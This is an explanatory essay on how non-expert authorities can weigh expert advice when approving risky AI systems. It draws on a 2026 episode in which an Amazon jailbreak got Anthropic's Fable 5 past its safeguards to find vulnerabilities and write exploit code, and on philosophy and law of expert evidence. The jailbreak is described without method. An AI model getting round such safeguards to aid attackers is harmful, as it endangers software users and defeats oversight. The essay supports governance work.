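# Expert advice for non-expert authorities that approve high-stakes AI decisions

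## Who approves risky AI systems, and who advises them

Ministers, judges, legislators and company directors hold most of the power to decide whether a company or government agency may release or use a high-stakes AI system, and under what conditions. Hardly any of them could assess a modern AI model alone, so they depend on technical experts, much as a judge in a poisoning trial depends on a toxicologist.

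The arrangement has three roles. The *applicant* is the company or agency that asks for approval. It usually has most of the evidence, including the model and the test results, and employs the engineers who know where the model fails. An *adviser* is an expert who informs the decision but does not make it. The *authority* is the person or body with the legal or corporate power to approve, restrict or refuse.

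The reason for separating advisers from authorities is older than AI. A virologist may be able to estimate how much a chatbot would help a poisoner, but nobody elected or appointed the virologist to decide whether a whole population should live with that risk in return for the chatbot's benefits. A minister or a judge has that mandate, and voters or a higher court can correct the result, but neither can tell a good virological estimate from a bad one. The applicant often knows more than both the adviser and the authority, and profits from approval. Separating the roles therefore leaves the decision to someone with a mandate to make it, but she has to trust people whose work she cannot check.

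### Kinds of authority

The most visible authorities are government officials. In the United States in 2026, the central figure was Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who came to office from finance. His department controls the export of sensitive technology.

Courts tend to get involved after another authority has made a decision. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in Northern California, granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending the full case) to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A judge in such a case rules on whether the government acted lawfully, and can decide who may use an AI system without ruling on whether it is safe.

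A legislature could also hold the power to approve. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposed that Congress approve the executive branch's riskiest uses of AI one by one. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment. A statute would then ban AI from those uses by default, with exceptions for narrow systems and for testing. To get the ban lifted for one system, the president would send Congress a technical description, the test results, the planned guardrails and a list of permitted users and purposes. After negotiation, Congress would pass an ordinary law covering only that deployment.

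O'Keefe models congressional approval of AI systems on the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse unlawful orders, and they have reason to, because they can go to prison for obeying them. An AI system that did the work of a whole department might obey any order, so its design would matter as much as the choice of the department's head. O'Keefe raises the objection that a gridlocked Congress would have to form detailed views on the safety of complex software, and proposes a new advisory office under Congress's sole control, with a permanent staff of technical experts, security clearances and its own secure computers. Most of the staff would be divided between the majority and minority parties, with some shared nonpartisan staff. This would give each party advisers it trusts, but it would also make members more likely to hear conflicting answers to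 a factual question and have to choose between them without technical training.

AI companies also have their own authorities. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee major releases and could delay one until safety concerns were addressed. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, but the other members at the time came from business, law and the army. Under Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the company described it in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic elect a share of its board that grows over time to a majority. The trustees choose the people who decide about models but do not make those decisions themselves. Both descriptions predate OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and Anthropic's move to list its shares, so they are a better guide to the original designs than to current powers.

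### The Fable and Mythos episode

In June 2026 the US government intervened for the first time to limit the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the background to April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their own systems first. The administration approved a list of 111 recipients. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that this damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, was already pressing for emergency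 export controls before the next model came out.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the NSA's director would use to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". It gave them the same 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under a closing clause, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model" or settle which organizations should do the technical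 work.

One week later, with none of this yet built, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable ran on the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with added safeguards against misuse. Before the release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards. Accounts differ on whether the US government approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source who said that officials had advance notice and did not object. A Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), cites a person who said that Anthropic had received approval. Both accounts come from people close to Anthropic.

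Advice from another company, Amazon, changed the government's position. Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon was an odd adviser because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells cloud computing to companies and governments. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request or on its own initiative.

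On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without details, and gave it 90 minutes. But David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license to export a particular product. US rules also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

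Reporters who saw the letter interpreted its reasoning differently. Reuters read it as expressing a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, in a story News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick could have named a danger without offering evidence that these particular models create it.

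Nobody denied that the Amazon method worked. With it, researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The dispute was over how much this added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked Fable only what ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Officials maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous capabilities.

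Anthropic, as the applicant, ran the comparison itself, and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. Still, anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could repeat the comparison, and no official has published a result that contradicts it.

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily, and on June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and agencies. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic said it blocked the Amazon technique over 99 percent of the time, but with more false alarms during ordinary programming. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear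 which changes had met the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreigners. A law firm's analysis, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, quotes the June 30 letter as reserving the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments". The exact terms of those commitments have not been disclosed.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes pre-approval of AI models, argued in a commentary that the government's justification for suspending access to Fable 5 rested on verbal evidence, "with no report of an expert-led evaluation process". The claim about verbal evidence comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, in which the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The evidence officials themselves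 held included Amazon's report.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the government's answer in testimony to a House committee. Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of letting the model spread, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and said none was required for a letter of this kind. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI by November 2026), the Commerce Department's center for testing frontier models.

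CAISI's only publicly known finding comes from the applicant, Anthropic, which wrote that the center's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. Anthropic's account does not show what CAISI told Lutnick on June 12, or whether anybody asked. Cato is right that no expert evaluation is on the public record, so outsiders have none to check, but Kessler's testimony is a reason not to conclude that there was none.

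### The unpublished framework

A White House official announced in early August that the voluntary framework was complete, but the administration then kept it secret. Most of what is known comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves. A covered model must have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but the text does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log all access. Various administration officials would take part, and no single office would be in charge.

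Companies had sent edits on a draft of the framework. At the August meeting, they could read the final version but not scan or photograph it, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that they were working essentially from memory. The final version contained no process for reporting incidents to the public. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

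The review may not be fully voluntary in practice. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government, and Kessler reminded companies that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the order. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but objects that a developer cannot predict whether the review will cover its model, learn the reasons for a decision, or appeal. She notes that export rules for encryption long combined published thresholds with secret methods of assessment.

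The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the executive order for having the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide whether a given model meets it, which leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which take no money from AI developers, assess the models, while cleared government agencies keep the final decision. This would again separate the adviser from the authority, but the process would take longer.

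### Older models, and an invented case

Other fields have faced this problem for much longer. Courts have opposing experts questioned in front of a judge who lacks their training, and sometimes appoint a neutral expert as well. Governments use standing scientific advisory committees, whose members deliberate together and give written advice. Surveillance warrants are the closest match for decisions made secretly and quickly, because a judge must rule after hearing only the side requesting the warrant.

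An invented case helps show what an AI authority could borrow from each. Suppose a country has an AI commissioner who can, by statute, approve the release of a frontier model, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The current commissioner is a retired judge who has decided hard cases for most of her life and has no scientific training.

A developer wants to offer its newest model to the public through an online service. Much of the model's commercial and medical value comes from its skill in biology, but the developer's own tests suggest that it might also help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has added safeguards that it considers sufficient, and it has asked for a prompt decision because a competitor is close behind.

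The commissioner can consult five advisers. The first is a microbiologist who works with dangerous pathogens. The second measures what AI models can do. The third specializes in breaking safeguards and used to work for the developer. The fourth studies why past biological weapons programs succeeded or failed, and the fifth is a statistician who estimates the risk of rare disasters. None of them has seen the model. The developer holds it, along with the record of every test it ran, including any that it left out of the application. Whether or not the advisers agree, the commissioner must make and sign the decision herself.

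## How a non-expert can judge expert advice

Suppose the commissioner's microbiologist thinks the new model would significantly help someone making a biological weapon, and the adviser who measures AI abilities thinks it would add little to what that person could already find. To tell which of them is right, the commissioner seems to need the knowledge she is consulting them for. Philosophers call this the *novice/expert problem*. Plato raised it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson who relies on an expert has to do so blindly.

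In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought this too pessimistic. A novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion but may still have reason to think they are good. Goldman distinguishes *esoteric* statements, which only people in the field can check, from *exoteric* ones, which outsiders can check too. A statement about how a mutation affects a virus is esoteric, while one about who pays the virologist is exoteric. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

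### Goldman's five kinds of evidence, applied to AI

The commissioner can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because she can't check its premises or how well they support its conclusion. But she can watch how the debate goes. If the microbiologist rebuts each of the other adviser's points but gets no rebuttals in return, Goldman thinks the commissioner may infer that the microbiologist probably knows more. This evidence is weak, and fluency is even weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can sound better informed than she is.

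In the dispute over Fable 5, officials never published a rebuttal of Anthropic's comparison with other models. The lack of a rebuttal is only weak evidence in Anthropic's favor, because the two sides weren't equally free to speak. An official with a good classified answer would have looked much the same from outside as one with no answer. An authority that wants to learn from a debate between advisers therefore needs to hear it where both sides can use all their evidence.

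Goldman shows that agreement from other experts can add no evidence. A guru's thousand followers, for example, add nothing to the guru's opinion if they would have repeated it whatever it was. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If she would agree 80 percent of the time in either case, the novice should ignore her agreement. An expert who has read a colleague's argument can still add evidence by agreeing with it if she first looked for objections the colleague missed, because she might have found a fatal one.

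In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that their opinions must be independent to add weight. He argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Whether or not Coady is right, advisers who rely on the same source can share its errors. If all five of the commissioner's advisers have read the same summary of the developer's tests, and the summary leaves out a bad result, all five may make the same mistake. She would learn more from two advisers who had run their own tests.

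Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, since a degree shows that established experts were satisfied with the holder's training. Credentials are fairly informative about the microbiologist, whose field has long-established qualifications. They are less informative about the adviser who breaks safeguards, because that work is new and people gain much of their experience in jobs at AI companies.

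An expert's interests are often the easiest evidence for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of more promising drugs. Knowing the experts' interests helps the commissioner most when only one of two experts has a stake, but in AI both often do. An adviser who used to work for the developer may have friends or shares there, while an adviser from a rival company would have a reason to oppose the developer. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to see, and it makes agreement within the field weaker evidence.

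Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for judging experts. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. An expert whose predictions keep coming true must know something, even if the novice never learns how she makes them. Novices can then give some credit to the people she trained and the colleagues she recommends.

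Such track records are hard to build for advice on approving AI models. Developers replace their models so often that an adviser may have judged only a few of the current kind. The most important predictions concern disasters that should almost never happen, so years without a disaster would not show whether an adviser who put the yearly risk at one in a thousand was more accurate than one who put it at one in a hundred thousand. If the commissioner refuses a model because an adviser warned against it, nobody finds out what its release would have done.

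Smaller predictions are easier to check. An adviser can predict how long a skilled team will need to get past a safeguard, and the commissioner will know within weeks whether the prediction was right. Even then, people may disagree about what the result means. Nobody denied that Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked, but the two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards had failed. The commissioner should have her advisers write down in advance what would count as a failure.

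### Brewer's coin toss and Anderson's markers

Scott Brewer, a legal philosopher, argued in 1998 that judges often have no rational way to choose between opposing scientists. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, describes how Brewer's argument rules out the judge's options one by one. A judge lacks the competence to assess the science herself. She can look for failures of ordinary logic, such as self-contradiction, but few scientific mistakes are so obvious to a layperson. A confident manner has no particular connection with being right. To rely on credentials, she would need to know which institutions to trust, and opposing experts often have equally good credentials anyway. Brewer concluded that when sincere experts with similar credentials disagree, a judge will on average do no better than by tossing a coin.

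Brewer objects that such a decision is arbitrary, even when it is correct. A court that flipped a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept its verdicts. Brewer held that the rule of law requires a reasoned basis for findings of scientific fact, and called this requirement *intellectual due process*. He proposed that one person with both legal authority and scientific training make the decision. Dillon objects that nobody can be an expert in every field that reaches a court, and proposes a permanent office of scientists inside the judiciary, with legal power to decide some scientific questions before trial. An AI commission could do the same, but its scientists would then have some of the power that separating advisers from authorities is meant to keep from them.

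Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful about laypeople. She argues that someone with a high school education and an internet connection can judge whether to trust a scientist by checking whether the scientist has the relevant expertise, is honest, and answers critics. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and leaders in the field itself. Conflicts of interest and selective use of data count against a scientist's honesty. To illustrate the third check, Anderson imagines someone who says that no fossils show one species turning into another. A paleontologist responds by describing a series of fossils leading from four-legged land animals to whales. If the first speaker then just repeats the claim, a listener who knows nothing about whales can still see that the speaker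 has not answered the paleontologist.

Anderson then asks laypeople to find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, using literature reviews, surveys of the field and reports by scientific academies. The answer was easy to find for climate change. She cites a 2004 survey of published papers, of which 75 percent endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25 percent took no position, and none rejected it.

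Brewer and Anderson mostly consider different situations. Brewer's conclusion concerns sincere experts who are about equally well qualified, and Anderson's method works best when a large field has reached a consensus and a few people reject it. The commissioner's problem is closer to Brewer's, because her advisers are all well qualified and there is no literature to review, since nobody outside the company has published anything about an unreleased model. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment when experts have not reached a consensus, but if an authority does that, every month of delay keeps the model's medical benefits from patients.

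Brewer's argument still leaves the commissioner better options than choosing at random. She can ask both advisers which test result would change their minds, note whether either refuses to answer, and then order the test. Anderson's markers help her exclude bad advisers, though they will often leave her with several good ones who disagree.

### The Daubert test and Rule 702

American courts have an official test for expert evidence. Under the 1923 case *Frye*, federal courts mainly asked whether an expert's method was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court replaced this approach in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case brought by families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects. It required trial judges to decide for themselves whether expert evidence was relevant and reliable before letting a jury hear it. When the case returned to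 a lower court, the judges there described themselves as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses" (quoted in Faigman, 2025, *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*).

The Supreme Court suggested several factors for judging reliability and made none of them decisive. Koehler (2018) counts five and calls them sensible but vague.

The judge considers whether anyone can test the expert's theory, and whether anyone has. The claim "This model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe" would do badly by this standard. "A team of five biologists with the model will not complete this laboratory task more often than a team without it" would do much better, because an experiment could disprove it.

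Peer review and publication come next. When the Bendectin case went back to the lower court, that court excluded the families' experts partly because none had published work on the drug in a scientific journal. *Peer Review and Publication* (Haack, 2007) notes that the same court admitted that publication does not guarantee that evidence is trustworthy. A journal is unlikely to review tests of an unreleased model before the commissioner has to decide, but she could arrange a review herself. Faigman co-founded a company that provided this service to courts. In one Mississippi case, it supplied two independent reviews of each side's expert reports on each main topic. Some lawyers liked the service, but many wanted only feedback that supported their case, and judges were reluctant to hire a for-profit company. The company closed in 2020.

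The method's *error rate* is how often it gives a wrong answer. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) reprints an exchange in which a judge asked a forensic expert for his error rate. He said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. His evidence may have helped to convict them, so the convictions could not show that it was right. An AI tester would make the same mistake by counting every refused application as a correct warning.

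The judge also considers whether standards and controls govern how the expert uses the method. One tester may try to break a safeguard for an hour, fail, and report that it is strong, while another breaks it after a week. Their results are comparable only if they follow the same rules about time, tools and when to stop.

General acceptance, the old *Frye* test, is still one of the factors. For AI, it is unclear whose acceptance counts, because many of the specialists work for applicants.

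In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that judges should examine an expert's conclusions as well as her methods. Two years later, in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, it extended the test to technical experts who are not scientists, and stressed that some of the test's factors may not apply to a given field.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now sets out the conditions. The expert must be qualified, and her specialized knowledge must help the judge or jury. Her testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable principles and methods. Since December 2023 the rule has expressly required the side offering the expert to show that her testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. *Daubert* had already adopted this standard of proof, but many judges had been more lenient. The rule also now requires that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application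 of the methods to the facts, which is meant to stop experts from claiming more than their methods support. Schachtman (2026), a lawyer who wants stricter screening, complains that courts still cite a permissive 1984 opinion, including in a February 2026 decision of the federal appeals court that hears patent cases.

Working through Rule 702 would help the commissioner. None of her five advisers has seen the model, so on most questions their opinions would not yet rest on sufficient facts. An adviser might also apply a sound method to an earlier version of the model and assume the result holds for the current one. But the rule only governs whether a jury may hear an expert, and two experts who contradict each other can both satisfy it.

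### How well judges apply the test

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges, with a 71 percent response rate for the telephone interview. The judges strongly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5 percent clearly understood *falsifiability*, the idea that evidence must be able to prove a scientific claim wrong. One judge explained it by saying, "I would want to know if the evidence was falsified". According to Dillon, only 4 percent clearly understood error rates, although 91 percent had called the concept useful. The interviewers offered definitions to anyone who asked, but only one of the 400 judges asked for the definition of error rate.

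By Dillon's account, 35 percent of judges clearly misunderstood falsifiability and 10 percent clearly misunderstood error rates. Most of the others gave answers that did not show whether they understood, so the earlier figures do not mean that 95 percent got the ideas wrong. For an AI authority, it is more worrying that so few judges asked for help. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) argues that judges seldom appoint neutral experts partly because they overrate their own ability to handle technical evidence.

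A judge might be unable to define a term and still recognize a bad study. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested this with Florida judges. Each judge read about an expert's research for a workplace sexual harassment case. The study was either sound or had one of three flaws: it had no control group, its experimenters could have biased the results, or it had a *confound*, meaning a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

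Neither the flaws nor publication made a significant difference to the judges' decisions. Only 17 percent would have admitted the evidence, and most of the judges who read about the sound study would have excluded it. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the study with the confound lower, but they were no better at noticing a missing control group or possible experimenter bias.

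Chorn and Kovera got a similar result in 2019, which Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarizes. They gave 111 judges and 95 lawyers a description of an expert's intelligence testing. In one version, the test was reliable and the psychologist had no expectation about the result. In the others, either the test was unreliable or the psychologist knew what result to expect. These differences did not affect the judges' decisions or how good they thought the science was, but this time the judges admitted the weak evidence at high rates. So judges who cannot tell good evidence from bad may be too strict in one setting and too lenient in another. In a second experiment, 192 mock jurors were no better at judging the test's quality after a lawyer had exposed its flaws in cross-examination.

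These experiments used written summaries of psychological evidence, whereas a judge in a real case has more time and hears from both sides. But studies of actual rulings are no more encouraging. Dillon cites an analysis of 693 criminal appeals from 1987 to 1998. It found no significant change in how often courts admitted expert evidence after *Daubert*, and that the *Daubert* factors influenced rulings less than older considerations such as relevance and the expert's qualifications.

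Training might help, though the evidence is thin. *Results from a National Survey of Judges Support New Efforts* (CSAFE, 2025), from a US research center on forensic statistics, describes a survey of 164 judges who had attended courses at the National Judicial College. The judges tended to underestimate how often forensic methods go wrong, but much less than laypeople and lawyers did. Judges with more training also said they excluded more evidence. That could mean training works, or that judges who already distrusted forensic evidence sought more training. Even if training does lead judges to exclude more evidence, they may not exclude the right evidence, as the Florida experiment showed.

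Randomized trials can separate these explanations, but the recent ones did not teach science. *Bureaucratic Training and State Capacity* (Chen, Ramos-Maqueda and Silveira, 2024) reports a trial in Peru in which teaching specialists observed and coached instructors at the national judicial academy. Judges in the coached instructors' courses got better grades and later handled their cases better by the researchers' measures. *Strengthening Judicial Independence* (Kayani and Shah, 2026) describes a trial in which about 180 Pakistani judges received four hours of online training in economic reasoning in December 2025. Half took a reasoning test before the training and half afterward. The training had a significant effect in "at least one" of the statistical models, which is weak support, and the study did not test whether the effect lasted.

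Faigman thinks judges are very unlikely ever to get enough scientific training, since many of them chose law partly to avoid mathematics. But an AI commissioner hears only one kind of case, so she could learn a few ideas well, starting with error rates.

### What a panel's warning is worth

Suppose that 5 percent of the models that developers submit are unsafe. A panel of advisers examines each one. It flags 80 percent of the unsafe models, and also, by mistake, 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

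| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

If the panel flags a model, the chance that it is unsafe is 40 out of 135, or about 30 percent. If the panel does not flag it, the chance is 10 out of 865, or about 1.2 percent. The first figure is much lower than the 80 percent or so that many people would expect, because safe models are so common that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the unsafe models flagged correctly. A flag is still informative, since it makes a model about six times as likely to be unsafe. Whether either risk is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be and what the public would lose if the model were refused.

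The answer depends heavily on the panel's error rates. If a more nervous panel caught the same 80 percent of unsafe models but flagged 30 percent of the safe ones, a model it flagged would have only a 12 percent chance of being unsafe. The two panels could write identical reports about the same model, and the commissioner could not tell from the reports that one warning was more than twice as likely to be right as the other.

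The same arithmetic shows why Goldman cared about independence. Suppose a second panel has the error rates in the table and also flags the model. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first panel's, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 30 percent to 77 percent. If it only copied the first panel's conclusion, the chance stays at 30 percent.

To learn a panel's error rates, the commissioner has to see its answers in cases where someone else knows the truth. She could have engineers prepare some models with known dangerous abilities and others without them, then mix these in with the real applications without telling the panel which are which. She would need many test models. If the panel caught eight out of ten dangerous ones, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. Even if the other figures were exactly right, the chance that an unflagged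 model is unsafe could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 3 percent. The dangers in prepared models may also be easier to catch than a new kind that nobody has thought to test for.

The test would not measure what share of the real applications are unsafe. If the true share were 1 percent instead of 5, an application flagged by the original panel would have a 7 percent chance of being unsafe. She should ask her advisers to estimate this share separately and to show how much their conclusion depends on it.

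## Which questions go to the experts and which to the authority

If the commissioner asks her advisers whether the new model is safe, she is asking both how likely it is to help someone kill people and whether that likelihood is acceptable. Under the standard division of labor, advisers estimate the risk and the authority decides whether to accept it. Most regulators agree with this in principle, but the two jobs overlap in practice.

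### Assessing a risk and accepting it

In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the word *trans-scientific* for questions that sound scientific but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of 150 millirem of radiation, about half what an American now gets from natural sources in a year. If harm is proportional to dose, that should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, but confirming it by experiment would take about eight billion mice. Another example was the chance of a severe reactor accident, since nobody can run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years and count the failures. Weinberg thought scientists could still say useful things about such questions, as long as they made clear where the science ended. The yearly chance that a released AI model contributes to a mass killing is also trans-scientific.

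In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council, in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, described the division between risk assessment and risk management that many regulators still use. *Risk assessment* is estimating whether a substance causes harm, how the harm changes with the dose, how much of it people are exposed to, and how large the resulting risk is. *Risk management* is deciding what to do about that risk, taking cost, law and politics into account. Congress wanted to know whether separate organizations should do the two jobs. The committee advised against it, because assessors who never talk to regulators may produce work that regulators can't use. But it wanted agencies to keep the two apart in their reasoning and their documents. It also found dozens of points in an ordinary cancer assessment where the science is unclear and the assessor has to choose an assumption.

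Risk standards that apply to AI make the same division. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *risk analysis*, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from *risk evaluation*, which compares the estimate with a limit that somebody should have set beforehand. It gives examples of such limits from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An engineer can check an aircraft against the aviation limit without deciding how many crashes the public should accept, because the regulator has already decided that.

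AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, such a threshold is only a stand-in for risk. It may specify how much help a model can give to someone making a weapon, but not how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill. If the commissioner's advisers report that the model has crossed the developer's threshold, she learns something about the model's abilities, but she still has to decide how much risk to accept.

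In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. sorted advisers into four roles according to their relation to the decision. A *pure scientist* publishes findings and leaves their use to others, while a *science arbiter* answers factual questions that the authority asks. An *issue advocate* argues for one choice. An *honest broker* sets out the available choices and the probable results of each. As an arbiter, the microbiologist would tell the commissioner how much the model helps with a particular laboratory task. As an advocate, she would urge the commissioner to refuse approval. As an honest broker, she would also describe options that nobody had mentioned, such as releasing a version without the biology skills, or giving the full version only to hospitals and licensed laboratories.

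Pielke thought arbiters work well when people broadly agree on values and the science is fairly certain. Neither condition holds for the commissioner, so she needs honest brokers as well. Pielke worried about *stealth advocacy*, in which an adviser who wants a particular outcome presents it as what the science requires. He did not object to open advocacy. The question "Is the model safe?" makes stealth advocacy easy, because an adviser can answer it in one word without revealing how much risk she was willing to accept.

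### Value judgments inside the estimates

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the scientific committees that advise the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she concluded that agencies and scientists negotiate the line between science and policy case by case. Both have reasons to move it, because calling a choice scientific spares officials from defending it politically and lets scientists make it. She thought committees often did better when they could negotiate with an agency than when somebody tried to impose a strict separation of science from policy.

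In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas found value judgments earlier in the process, when pathologists examine slides. She discussed an experiment on rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists evaluated the same rat liver slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumors because some slides were borderline. Counting borderline slides as cancer leads to more false alarms, while not counting them leads to more missed cancers. Nothing on the slide shows which mistake is worse. An AI tester has the same problem when a model gives a half-correct answer about growing a pathogen.

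How bad each kind of mistake would be also affects how much evidence is enough. Suppose that approving an unsafe model would be *L* times as bad as refusing a safe one, and that *p* is the probability that this model is unsafe. Refusing is then better when *p* × *L* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 9, the commissioner should refuse any model with more than a 10 percent chance of being unsafe. If *L* is 99, she should refuse at anything above 1 percent. With the same evidence, an adviser who thinks the chance is 4 percent would call the model acceptable in the first case and unacceptable in the second.

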